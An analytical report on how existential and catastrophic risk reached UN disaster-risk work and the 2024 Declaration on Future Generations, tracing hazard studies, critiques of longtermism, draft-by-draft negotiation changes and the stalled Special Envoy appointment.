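Clarissa Rios Rojas, a Peruvian researcher at CSER, introduced the subject at a plenary of the review. *Statement from Clarissa Rios Rojas on behalf of CSER at the Midterm Review Plenary 2* (Rios Rojas, 2022) describes existential risks as those "that can make the whole of humanity collapse". Speaking as a person from the global south, she also acknowledges that countries there have other problems right now. Anyone who raises extinction at the UN has to deal with this objection, because most member states have disasters every year that they can't afford to handle.

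Stauffer and a team of co-authors then wrote a 61-page study for the review. UNDRR's *Thematic Study* (2023), which concentrates on biotechnology and AI, argues that a global worst-case scenario is becoming more likely because of technology. It says that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits in the past, but that this is no longer true. It also says that technologies have unintended effects, cause accidents and get misused, while the institutions that govern risk fall further behind. In its summary, UNDRR also endorses the legal point that existential risk and technological hazards both fall within the Sendai Framework.

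Stauffer presented the study in May 2023 at an online workshop attended by 108 people from 52 countries. IRDR's *New Technology vs Disaster Risk Reduction* (2023), from an international research programme on disasters, summarises his core argument that regulation develops more slowly than data about risks, and much more slowly than technology. A government that waits for evidence of harm before it acts will therefore always be late, and if the risk is existential, it may never get the chance to act. He called this reactive style of governance the core vulnerability and proposed three improvements to how states carry out the Sendai Framework, with a particular focus on technological hazards.

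Stauffer's case for including AI was more unusual. People use language to produce and share knowledge, and they need shared knowledge to coordinate. Stauffer argued that AI may change how societies use knowledge and how information spreads, and that without adequate governance this could escalate into an existential risk. This is a plausible route to serious trouble, but the argument needs several more steps to get from confused public debate to extinction. It is also quite different from the more familiar worry that AI systems will escape human control.

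### Ten hazards out of 302

Stauffer and colleagues published the second report on 14 September 2023, jointly with UNDRR, the International Science Council and CSER. The council represents scientific academies and unions around the world. Of the seven authors, two came from the Simon Institute, two from CSER, and one each from UNDRR, the council and University College London. The Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey.

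UNDRR and the council had earlier drawn up a list of 302 hazards, ranging from hail to cyberattacks. Stauffer and colleagues wanted to know which of them could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They reviewed the academic literature, held two online consultations with experts, in September 2022 and March 2023, and surveyed specialists in networks linked to UNDRR, using 254 of the responses.

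For each hazard, they divided the number of respondents who thought it could escalate by the number who gave an opinion either way. All 26 people who judged international armed conflict thought it could, so it scored 100%. Flash floods split opinion, with 38 for and 39 against, and scored 49%. The team left out any hazard with fewer than five responses. These ten came out on top, in no order of importance:

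- Geological: volcanic gases and aerosols.
- Biological: deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms.
- Technological: nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from internet-connected devices.
- Social: international armed conflict, and environmental damage from conflict.

The method's obvious weakness is that a score measures how far a self-selected group agrees and doesn't measure how bad or how likely the outcome would be. If only five people judged a hazard and all said yes, it would score higher than one with 95 in favour and 5 against. As armed conflict shows, a hazard could make the list on the views of about a tenth of the respondents. This may help explain why the list includes algal blooms but not asteroids. The list is best treated as a starting point for discussion, and Stauffer and colleagues warn that it isn't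 exhaustive.

AI could not have been among the ten hazards, because it was not on UNDRR's list of 302. Respondents added it, along with climate change, and the team put both in a separate category for forces that create or amplify other hazards. This was probably the survey's most useful result, because it revealed a gap in UNDRR's list. The team suggested that the office use the finding in its next update.

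The literature review has more on how severe the risks are. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of a very large volcanic eruption at one in six per century and note that no global fund is dedicated to preparing for one. They cite an estimate that famine after a nuclear war could kill up to 5 billion people. They judge engineered pandemics less likely than natural ones but potentially worse, because a designer could make a pathogen spread faster or resist existing vaccines.

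Their pages on AI read much like an introduction to AI safety. The team covers misuse in biological research, autonomous weapons, faulty military decisions, and systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and concludes that AI poses an existential risk "in and of itself". The only source they cite for that phrase is the thematic study, which Stauffer had led a few months earlier, so a sceptical official who checked the footnote would have found only the Simon Institute's own work. Other researchers have argued the point in far more depth, and the team cites some of them elsewhere.

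The team drew ten shared characteristics from the hazards, such as exponential growth and the ability to overwhelm normal emergency services, and matched each with a weakness in governance and a past disaster. The West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 illustrates poor preparation. The example of rules lagging behind technology is the work of two laboratories that made bird flu more transmissible between mammals in 2011, which set off a belated debate about whether anyone should do such research. The team acknowledges that none of the ten disasters came close to being a global catastrophe. The examples show that governments struggle with much smaller events, which is a good reason to doubt that they could cope with larger ones. The examples are less helpful for working out what would work, since a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity might disrupt systems that Ebola did not affect.

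The recommendations are sensible and rather general. Stauffer and colleagues want governments to:

- give the worst risks to central parts of government, because disaster agencies can't carry them as an extra burden;
- look for "circuit-breaker" actions that stop a disaster from growing;
- build such actions into existing emergency plans and test the plans regularly;
- plan jointly with the other institutions responsible, and work closely with companies;
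- help countries with weaker systems to strengthen them.

The report adds that risk assessments usually favour the most likely events, and that governments must also focus on the hazards with the greatest potential to escalate. This is the most longtermist line in the report, but it has no deadline or budget, and no particular government has to respond to it.

### What did UNDRR do with it?

UNDRR followed up with two online discussions, one on the implications for risk research and one on those for governance. UNDRR's director chaired the second, which brought the subject to practitioners who would not normally read the EA Forum. UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue* lists a NASA disasters manager, a health attaché from the US mission in Geneva and a former head of Jamaica's disaster office among the speakers.

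*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a longer introduction to the field, appeared in May 2025. It was written by two of the CSER researchers who had worked on the hazards report, and it covers the field's history, its definitions and how governments manage such risks. According to its terms of reference, UNDRR and the council commissioned it to help prepare the 2023 report. Its publication two years later is therefore weaker evidence of continuing interest at UNDRR than the date suggests, though Sundaram and Mani updated it.

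There is little evidence that the work changed UNDRR's ordinary programme. The Secretary-General's 2024 report on the Sendai Framework opens with record heat, floods and wildfires, and mentions technological change in a list of global trends, between demographic shifts and inequality. UNDRR's *Special report on the use of technology for disaster risk reduction* describes AI as a tool for tasks such as early warning and hazard analysis. This focus is reasonable for an office whose member states mostly need help with storms and floods, but it also suggests that existential risk remained a side project there. The proposal for a global risk report got further, and IISD reports that the UN released the first edition in July 2025.

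The next real chance to include extreme technological risks is in the agreement that will replace the Sendai Framework after 2030. IRDR (2026) expects governments to start negotiating it in 2027 and notes that it will need broad political consensus. Governments could use the definitions and arguments in the 2023 studies to write these risks into the text. If they leave them out, UNDRR will have little reason to return to the subject.

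### Whose idea of existential risk?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the concept came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the most influential way of studying existential risk has a particular moral outlook built into its definitions. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and find three beliefs underneath it:

1. Transhumanism holds that enhanced or digital successors to humans could have much longer and better lives than ours.
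2. Total utilitarianism holds that more happy lives make the world better, whoever has them and whenever they live.
3. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever is expected to have the best effect on the very long run.

Together these make the future enormously valuable. Cremer and Kemp quote an estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if humanity stays on Earth, and one of 10<sup>58</sup> happy simulated lives if it spreads through space. Even using the lower figure, a project that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million has an expected benefit of 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-6</sup>, or 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. On this arithmetic, a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh almost anything a government might do for its present citizens.

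The outlook also affects what counts as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who coined the term, defined an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. In his typology, failing to reach technological maturity, roughly the most productive and powerful technology possible, can be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp ask readers to imagine people living fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress. Bostrom's definition puts this in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which they suspect most people would find odd.

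Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that these are minority views. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Neither figure measures what people in general think about extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can still be correct, but they are concerned about relying on it alone to make choices for all of humanity. *Democratising Risk*, in the version published in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), argues that defining existential risk by loss of value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". It proposes separating the study of how humanity might die out from the question of what kind of future would be best, and opening decisions about these risks to a much wider public.

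One reply is that concern about extinction doesn't require any of the three beliefs. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that people can also care about it because of what they owe to past generations, or because a wise civilisation would look after itself. He defines existential risk by humanity's "longterm potential", but wants people to become safe first and then take their time deciding what to do with that potential. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons show why many moral traditions should worry about extinction, but not why they should accept strong longtermism. They seem right, but a government doesn't need strong longtermism to justify doing a lot about extinction risk. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting anybody in the future, and that would justify a substantial budget in most health ministries.

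Another reply is that the field has changed. Sundaram and Mani describe three waves of research. Scientists worried by their own inventions started the field, philosophers such as Bostrom gave it a theory, and people from many disciplines now study how disasters spread through connected systems. Sundaram and Mani also mention newer groups that try to widen the range of views, such as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on Latin American perspectives. But their publication figures partly support Cremer and Kemp. Authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8% of the English-language papers they counted, compared with 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. They found no institution in Asia or Africa that focuses explicitly on these risks. A search limited to English will miss some work, though surely not enough to reverse this imbalance.

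### The word or the idea?

Cremer and Kemp imagine a society that is fair and sustainable but whose technology no longer advances. It is a useful test of which idea of existential risk the UN adopted, because it would be a catastrophe under the original longtermist idea but not under a plainer concern with human survival.

| Text | What "existential" covers | Would the stuck society count? |
|---|---|---|
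| Ord, essay in a UN report, 2020 | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Possibly |
| *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | Human extinction is the example, with no definition | Apparently not |
| UNDRR, thematic study, 2023 | The worst-case scenario at a global scale | Apparently not |
| Stauffer and colleagues, hazards report, 2023 | Extinction, or irreversible collapse of society worldwide | No |
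| Sundaram and Mani, review, 2025 | Several definitions, none of them settled | Depends on the definition |

The UN and its partners adopted both the term "existential risk" and the idea that several very different dangers belong together because any of them might end civilisation, and they added AI to the list. But they mostly left out lost potential, digital people and the settlement of space. Ord included "potential" in a UN publication under his own name, and he wrote again for the development programme's 2022 report, about the institutions humanity would need. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, a blog post that reprints part of that piece, responds that communities matter as well as big institutions.

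The hazards report is in some ways the kind of study Cremer and Kemp were asking for. Stauffer and colleagues remark that definitions from moral philosophy tend to focus on the end state, and they study how hazards escalate instead. They analyse risk in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as disaster specialists usually do. Cremer and Kemp had listed a 2018 paper that did this among the few alternatives to the techno-utopian approach, and had complained that hardly anyone used its method. CSER employed Kemp as well as two of the report's authors, so the UN was hearing from the critics' part of the field as well as from Oxford philosophers. The Simon Institute had its own reason to accept this approach, since it had already found that techno-utopian remedies put officials off.

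The report's definition of a global catastrophe still reflects some of the older thinking. Under that definition, a catastrophe can include a change in "the future trajectory of humanity", a phrase that few disaster managers would have chosen.

The UN also considers a much shorter future. In its response to *Our Common Agenda*, Our Future Agenda refers to a commitment to the 10 billion people yet to be born this century. That is a millionth of the lower estimate that Cremer and Kemp quote. The Simon Institute evidently noticed the gap, because it planned to advise the Secretary-General's advisory board on how to account for generations after 2100.

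The distinction between extinction and a disaster that some people survive matters mainly for setting priorities. Longtermists give extinction far more weight. The UN reports place the two close together on one scale, and an official could prepare for both without deciding how much more to spend on preventing extinction. For now the disagreement makes little practical difference, because governments spend so little on either that the same first steps, such as better disease surveillance and a fund for extreme volcanic eruptions, would make sense under both views.

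## What did advocates ask for in the Declaration on Future Generations, and what did they get?

The reports of 2020 to 2023 brought existential risk into UN publications, but no government had to agree with them. The Declaration on Future Generations was harder to influence because 193 states had to accept every line. Advocates got the definition of future generations they wanted, plus one review meeting and one report. They did not get a standing forum or a clear endorsement of an envoy, and the text never mentions existential risk.

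### Who was in the coalition?

The best guide to the coalition is *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Salinas Leyva and colleagues, 2023), a memo for the ministers who met in New York in September 2023 to prepare the Summit. It lists 15 contributors, two of whom worked for organisations with roots in effective altruism. Malou Estier was at the Simon Institute, and José Villalobos was at the Legal Priorities Project, which researched how law can protect people in the long-term future.

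The other 13 contributors came from elsewhere. They included Thomas Hale, a professor at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and three people from the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work. Cat Tully came from the School of International Futures, which promotes foresight in government, and Nudhara Yusuf from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The rest included people from an African partnership for future generations, a Moroccan environmental training centre, a futures institute in Copenhagen, the International Chamber of Commerce and a network of young space professionals.

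Effective altruists probably contributed more to the coalition's arguments than two names out of 15 would suggest. Eight months before the September memo, the Blavatnik School had published the fullest case for a declaration, *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* by Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023). Two of its four authors, Toby Ord and Finlay Moorhouse, were effective altruists, and Moorhouse had summarised *Our Common Agenda* for the EA Forum. The memo recommends this brief as further reading, along with three papers from the Legal Priorities Project's website.

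They had also known some of the other campaigners for years. *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), a paper commissioned for *Our Common Agenda*, thanks Ord, staff of the World Future Council and The Elders, and Wales's Future Generations Commissioner for their help.

This coalition was a small part of the advocacy around the declaration. The United Nations' *Compilation of Stakeholders' written inputs for the Declaration on Future Generations* has about 150 entries, including ones from Amnesty International, Save the Children, a trade union confederation, the Baha'i community and the Guides and Scouts of Finland. The Simon Institute isn't listed under its own name, but an Oxford climate project it worked with is.

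Only states could negotiate, so advocates had to work through them. In a guide to the process, the School of International Futures (2024) told its "loose global community of future-interested citizens" that the Declaration was the priority. It urged them to lobby their own governments before 19 April, the deadline for national delegations to send comments on the first draft.

### What did they want?

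In the January 2023 brief, Hale and colleagues asked for a short text. They pointed out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has fewer than 1,800 words, and warned that drafters would come under pressure to add "parochial interests and pet issues". They proposed including only issues with important effects that last far into the future and that people alive now have some control over. These criteria gave them four themes: a sustainable planet, responsible stewardship of new technology, existential risk and long-term development.

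Hale and colleagues begin their argument about existential risk with a point the Simon Institute had made about global public goods, that each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Future people can't pay for that work, and they can't vote or complain. The odds of a disaster in any one year can also look small enough to ignore, even when the odds over a lifetime do not. For example, a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 55% chance of happening at least once in 80 years. They concluded that a declaration should not take for granted that future generations will exist, and that it should cover even very unlikely risks.

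They also wanted two institutions. The first was a "voice" for future generations inside the UN, preferably a High Commissioner rather than a Special Envoy, because the office would have more independence and resources, and the UN has only two High Commissioners, for human rights and for refugees. The second was a standing forum where governments could compare what they were doing, without making binding decisions. States would also review and reaffirm the Declaration's principles about every 25 years.

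Advocates scaled back their demands before states had considered them. In the September memo, they asked for a definition, a voice and a forum, and its closing messages to ministers mention an envoy but no High Commissioner. The memo never uses the word "existential". Hale and colleagues don't explain why, but the most likely reason is that a chamber of commerce and an environmental training centre could both support a voice and a forum, while the Simon Institute had already found that talk of extinction put officials off. The institute was still interested in the subject. A month earlier, *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1* (Estier, 2023) had stressed the need to prevent existential catastrophes.

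A joint submission on the Pact from Future of Climate Cooperation, the Simon Institute, the Blavatnik School and others suggests that states should recognise a duty to ensure that future generations "live and thrive", including people born many centuries from now. The call to ensure that people live at all retains the older idea of existential risk reduction, in softer language.

The submission is more ambitious about national governments. It recommends an office for future generations in every country, and describes reserving seats in parliament and making it easier to sue on behalf of future people as good practice. It also proposes a UN report on future generations every five years. In a separate submission, the School of International Futures wanted governments to assess whether their policies were fair to different generations. It also wanted a way to hold them accountable for the result.

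By April 2024, the coalition had worked out what the envoy would do all day. Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva (2024), in *A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations*, describe someone who would:

- press states and UN bodies to apply the Declaration;
- bring together national commissioners and parliamentary committees;
- publish regular reviews of progress;
- help to produce reports on future risks;
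- check important UN decisions for their effects on future people.

The advocates acknowledged that Guterres did not need permission to appoint an envoy, and he had already written in March 2023 that he intended to do so. They wanted states to welcome the plan because political support would make it easier to raise money from governments or foundations.

Existential risk still had public advocates. In their open letter *Long-view leadership on existential threats*, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders told leaders heading to the Summit that no country could tackle the biggest risks alone. The School of International Futures' *Long-term governance* lists existential risks, climate change, emerging technologies and long-term development among the key considerations for the Declaration. These are nearly the same four themes as in the January 2023 brief.

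### From the zero draft to the final text

The Netherlands and Jamaica, the co-facilitators, circulated the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) on 26 March. The *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) followed in late May, and *REV2* and *REV3* came before the Summit. The drafts do not record which state asked for which change, so explanations of the changes are partly guesswork.

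Advocates came closest to getting what they asked for on the definition of future generations. The final wording is very close to what the coalition had recommended from the Maastricht Principles, a 2023 statement by legal experts and civil society groups. In the zero draft, the definition was the last line of the preamble and slightly longer. It also described these generations as "yet to come" and said they would "eventually" inherit the planet. The co-facilitators trimmed it and moved it near the top in revision 1, and it stayed the same after that.

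The definition filled a gap, because states had promised since the late 1980s to consider future generations without agreeing on who they were. Nolan (2024), in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts*, argues that vague definitions, especially of how future generations differ from children, have hampered environmental lawsuits and judges' handling of them. For longtermists, though, the wording is odd because it describes people who "will inherit" the planet and so takes their existence for granted, which Ord and his co-authors had asked states not to do.

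According to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*, the Maastricht Principles recognise future generations as holders of human rights. States dropped this, the principles' main claim, while revising the declaration. In the zero draft, the "rights" of future generations to thrive had to be "guaranteed". "Rights" became "ability" in revision 1 and "opportunity" in revision 2, where states only had to "ensure" it. A passage on health changed similarly. At first, states would guarantee the "rights of future generations" to health, but by revision 3 they would protect a general right to health, for the well-being of "present and future generations".

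The follow-up paragraph changed the most. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators offered four options, which states could combine:

1. Encourage the Secretary-General to appoint an envoy.
2. Create an annual forum or high-level meeting, which would review the Declaration every five years or so.
3. Put future generations on the General Assembly's agenda.
4. Request an annual report.

Revision 1 left these clauses unchanged. In revision 2, the co-facilitators changed "Encourage" to "Request", which would have made the call for an envoy an instruction. But they also replaced the annual forum with a meeting every five years, and the annual report with a "[periodic]" one. Under revision 3, states would "take note" of the proposal for an envoy, hold one meeting and receive one report. Revision 3 also dropped the agenda item, and the adopted Declaration has the same clauses.

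In the Stimson Center's *The Pact for the Future and the Intergenerational Multiplier Effect*, written after revision 3, Nudhara Yusuf and Eliane el Haber call this paragraph the most critical part of the draft. They describe the envoy, a high-level forum (by then a single meeting) and a review report as essential if the Declaration is to be more than "nice ideas".

The wording on long-term assessment was weak from the start. At first, states would be "transforming" their accounting systems by "promoting the use of future impact assessments". Revision 3 changed "Transforming" to "Strengthening" and called the assessments "forward-looking" and "evidence-based", but still didn't require states to carry them out. A government could comply by holding a conference to promote them, and the clause lacks the accountability that the School of International Futures wanted.

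Existential risk was missing from the Declaration from the start, and none of the four drafts contains the words "existential" or "catastrophic". The closest passage is a commitment to invest in preparing for "future global shocks". States added "crises and challenges" to this passage, which made it broad enough to cover almost any problem. (The Pact has separate passages on global shocks.) Revision 3 mentioned seeking a world "without nuclear weapons", but the adopted text does not.

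The co-facilitators also dropped the call for safe technology. The zero draft called for "safe, secure and trustworthy technology", and they later added "ethical". In revision 3, they replaced the phrase with the "responsible and ethical use" of science and technology, and put much more emphasis on closing gaps between countries. This was a small loss for anyone who wanted the Declaration to address dangerous technology, though it mattered less because states were negotiating on AI in the Compact.

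| Asked for | Drafted | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A definition separate from youth | Yes, in every draft | Yes |
| Existential risk as a priority | Never | No, only "shocks, crises and challenges" |
| A High Commissioner, later an envoy | "Encourage", then "Request" an envoy | "Take note" of the proposal |
| A standing forum | An annual forum or meeting, then one every five years | One meeting |
| Regular reports | Annual, then "periodic" | One report |
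| Assessment of policies, with accountability | Promotion of "future impact assessments" | Promotion of "forward-looking" assessments, without accountability |
| National offices for future generations | Never | No |
| A short, focused text | 7 principles and 10 commitments | 10 principles and 13 commitments |

### What does the adopted text commit states to?

The Declaration has a preamble, ten principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions. The principles cover peace, human rights, development, solidarity between generations, the environment, science and technology, gender equality, disability, racism and a working multilateral system. The commitments address many of the same subjects in more detail, and add migration, education, health, culture and population change.

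Most of the Declaration's principles and commitments are what the UN promises people who are already alive. Future generations appear in three of the ten principles and four of the 13 commitments. The brief was right to warn about pet issues. States pledged to support "physical education and sport" and to cooperate on returning cultural property. These may be good causes, but they would fail the brief's three tests. The zero draft was hardly better focused, since it mentioned future generations in five of its 17 principles and commitments.

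These parts use firm verbs but specify no amount, date or responsible official. States "will observe" the principles, "pledge to" meet the commitments, and "will implement, institutionalize and monitor" them by "leveraging" science, "investing in" preparedness, "enhancing" cooperation and so on. Each government can decide for itself what counts as compliance. The actions are also subject to national constitutions, and the UN will help states carry out the Declaration only "upon their request", a condition that first appeared in revision 2.

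The actions about the UN's own work are a little more useful. In them, member states ask the UN system to use more foresight, advise on the long-term effects of policies and foster a "future-oriented" culture. Earlier drafts said "adopting" such a culture, which implied that someone could check whether it had happened. A motivated official could use these lines to justify a new project, though the lines provide no staff for it.

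Only two clauses of the Declaration give somebody a definite task with a date. One provides for a review meeting in the session that starts in September 2028, and the other provides for a report by the Secretary-General for that meeting. The clause on the envoy left Guterres free to decide whether to appoint one, as he had been before.

That is much less than the 2023 brief proposed, but campaigners can still use it in their own countries. For example, a parliamentary committee can remind its government that it promised a "whole-of-government approach" to evaluating policies that affect future generations, and ask what it will report in 2028.

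### Too weak, or too strong?

Many critics thought states had promised too little. Surasky (2024), in *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1*, judged the first revision "far below expectations". Of its 12 commitments, he found only one that was both new and really about future generations, a commitment on solidarity and dialogue between generations. The principles mostly repeated older texts, and he thought the only workable new actions were about how the UN itself operates.

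Surasky also said that the drafters had avoided hard questions. He asked how anyone could represent future people in more than a formal sense when nobody knows what they will want, and how the present and the future should share burdens and benefits. He complained that the draft left out justice between generations. States later added a reference to "justice and equity" in the preamble, but only in a remark about what national laws, cultures and religions already do, and his other questions remained open.

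Peace Child International criticized the zero draft more bluntly. It said the UN had made these promises many times and failed to keep them, so repeating them would not help. It wanted researchers to identify exactly which present activities harm future people, and international law to prohibit those activities. This would be stronger, but General Assembly declarations don't bind states, and governments that would not accept the word "rights" were very unlikely to accept bans.

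Young observers in New York told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that negotiators had progressively "watered down" the language on youth and future generations. They also thought that security had taken priority over climate change. The drafts support some of this, since the zero draft promised to "guarantee climate justice" and the adopted text only notes that the concept is important "for some".

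*Back to the Future?*, a 2024 SIDIBlog post by legal scholars, agrees that the Pact and the Declaration fell short, and blames the compromises that consensus required. It found that the deepest split was between richer and developing countries, rather than between East and West. This fits the changes in Revision 3 of the Declaration, which added references to the right to development, the special problems of poor and vulnerable countries, and the principle that countries have different responsibilities for climate change.

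Those changes are probably related to a worry that the agenda would help people in 2200 at the expense of people who are poor now. Dentico reports in *UN Summit of the Future Fails to Address the Present* that prominent delegates and civil society groups saw the Summit as a distraction from the world's failure to meet its development goals for 2030. She thinks that grand visions are hard to judge while governments ignore their past commitments and international law. Humphreys goes further in *Against future generations* and rejects appeals to future generations in climate debates altogether, arguing that they obscure important distinctions.

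Advocates had several answers. In the September memo, Hale and colleagues call meeting the 2030 goals the most important step anyone can take now for future generations. This is reassuring, but if the existing goals matter most, a sceptical minister could reasonably ask why the UN needs a new declaration.

The January brief has a better answer: preventing a crisis usually costs less than recovering from it. Its example is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, the United States spent less than $10 billion a year on pandemic prevention, and the world perhaps twice that. Estimates of the eventual economic damage reach $50 trillion, about 250 times what the world would have spent over a decade at that rate. The comparison doesn't show how much of the damage extra spending would have prevented, but preventing even 1% of it would have saved $500 billion, and people alive today would have received most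 of the benefit.

The brief adds that most people born in the rest of this century will live in the Global South, so a government that takes them seriously must also pay attention to poor countries. This is a good reply to those who picture future people as rich Westerners. The argument is weaker for the centuries after 2100, which matter most to longtermists, and it doesn't settle what to do when interests conflict. For example, a fund for extreme volcanic eruptions and a vaccination programme may compete for the same money. The Declaration gives no guidance on such cases.

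Most of the final declaration is about the needs of living people, the opposite of what critics had feared. For future people, it provides a definition of "future generations" and a meeting.

Rights raise a separate problem, because a government could cite the rights of billions of unborn people as an excuse for neglecting the living. Courts might also enforce those rights. The January brief describes how Germany's constitutional court used a clause on future generations in 2021 to impose climate obligations on the government, and it expresses hope that a declaration would inspire more legal protection. Governments that dislike such rulings had a reason to prefer the word "opportunity". Some supporters of abortion rights might also worry about recognizing rights for people who are not yet born, even though the definition refers to whole generations and not to pregnancies.

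States dealt with this by denying any conflict. In the preamble, they call investing in peace, development and human rights "the most effective way" to safeguard future generations. This is often true, since well-governed countries at peace tend to leave their children better off. But it is also convenient for 193 governments to agree on, because it commits them only to what they had already promised.

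Some scholars object to how lawyers imagine future people. Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, argues that environmental law's idea of future generations includes only some humans and no other species. *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023), a reply to Humphreys, draws on indigenous law and environmental court cases to argue that the global discussion is broader than he allows. The Declaration mentions Indigenous peoples' rights and other cultures' traditions of caring for future generations, but not the interests of future animals.

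### The adoption

Surasky had called the negotiations the least open of any UN conference in 30 years. Russia also complained about the process, though it wanted a weaker text. On the morning of 22 September 2024, it was still unclear whether states would approve the Pact. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reports that Guterres had prepared three speeches: one for approval, one for rejection and one for an unclear result.

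Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, said that "no one is happy with this pact". According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, he asked the Assembly's president to postpone the decision or, failing that, to consider an amendment. DW reports that the amendment stressed non-interference in countries' internal affairs and urged the UN to avoid duplicating work.

States never voted on the amendment itself. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 countries, proposed that the Assembly take no action on it, and Mexico supported the motion. The motion passed by 143 votes to seven, ending Russia's attempt. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted against it.

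The Declaration then passed as an annex to the Pact, so no state had to take a separate position on future generations. Russia did not block the package but distanced itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact.

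## What has been done with the Declaration since 2024?

After the Summit, Guterres promised more than once to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations. He still hasn't, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. The UN's other work on the Declaration has been slow and hard to see from outside. The most substantial policy connected with it comes from the European Commission, which had its own reasons for acting.

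### What happened to the Envoy?

The fullest account is *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026) by Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar. It reports that Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, told a conference in Hamburg a few weeks after the Summit that Guterres would appoint the Envoy "in the coming weeks". Campaigners believed him, and a month later the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) was already discussing possible candidates and praising the UN for moving fast.

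In December 2024, the Fifth Committee approved only $2.9 million and seven new posts to begin carrying out the Pact, according to IISD. Guterres had asked for $8.5 million. He still repeated his promise to appoint an Envoy, telling member states that he would do so "later this year", according to the United Nations transcript of his speech. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025) dates the meeting to 26 March 2025.

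Two months later, in the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), Guterres asked states to fund an Office of the Special Envoy from the regular budget, which would have given the post a steadier income than donations.

States refused in June. *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*, a United Nations University blog post by Adam Day, attributes the decision to a "Member State–led budgetary committee". Neither Day nor Tilbury names the committee or explains its reasons. At the Committee for Programme and Coordination, which reviews the UN's work plans, Russia dissociated itself from references to implementing the Pact and its annexes in one part of the plans (United Nations, 2025). But that part concerned coordination among UN agencies, and nobody has shown that Russia blocked the Envoy.

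By the end of July, Guterres's office had finished the terms of reference and a budget for the post. The UN's public tracker marks this step "Completed" because the milestone was only to have the documents ready "when relevant". But the same page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold, pending further decisions by Member States".

Little had changed by the end of 2026. Kenya was still asking for an Envoy in July, and the tracker still listed the appointment as on hold when Tilbury checked it in August. On 1 December, the United Nations University's podcast *Meeting the Needs of Future Generations, Part 2* (2026) discussed how to establish such envoys.

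### Was it the money?

The UN had two separate money problems. States were cutting its budget, which sets how much it may spend, and many were paying their dues late, so it was also short of cash.

The UN already had a serious cash problem in 2024. It began that year with record arrears of $859 million and a cash deficit of $405 million, and would have defaulted on payments by August if it had spent its full budget. Guterres aimed to hold back $350 million, but in the autumn the UN still had to borrow from two reserve funds and the accounts of closed tribunals. States eventually paid, but $490 million arrived only in December.

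Late payment also strains the UN's budget the following year. The UN must return unspent money to states as credits against later dues, even if it left the money unspent because the cash hadn't arrived. Guterres warned that $299 million in such credits would worsen a shortage in 2026, and asked states to suspend them. By early March 2025, he was trying to hold back about $600 million, or 17% of the year's spending.

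Guterres launched UN80 on 11 March 2025, two weeks before he repeated his promise of an Envoy. Day says the programme was driven by the need to cut budgets by 20%, largely because the United States had withdrawn funding. Guterres explained in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Fifth Committee on the revised estimates* that his staff had prepared most of the 2026 budget before UN80 began, which may explain the request for a new office in May despite the cuts. That first version of the budget would have added 134 posts outside the UN's special political missions.

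The revised proposal, in September, reduced spending by 15.1% compared with 2025, according to IISD, and allAfrica's *United Nations Revises 2026 Regular Budget Proposal* puts the cut in posts at 18.8%. In December the General Assembly restored some of the money and approved $3.45 billion. This was about $200 million more than the revised request and 7% less than the approved 2025 budget, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). By then the Envoy's post was no longer in the proposal.

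The cash shortage and UN80 explain fairly well why states would not pay, but they can't be the whole explanation. States had already given Guterres only about a third of what he wanted for the Pact in December 2024, before UN80 existed. He also could have appointed an Envoy without using their dues, if donors were willing to pay. According to the tracker, he was waiting for further decisions by member states, although the Declaration didn't require him to. He probably judged that a new senior appointment would annoy governments that had just refused to fund it, when he needed their support for UN80.

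### The case for a donor-funded Envoy

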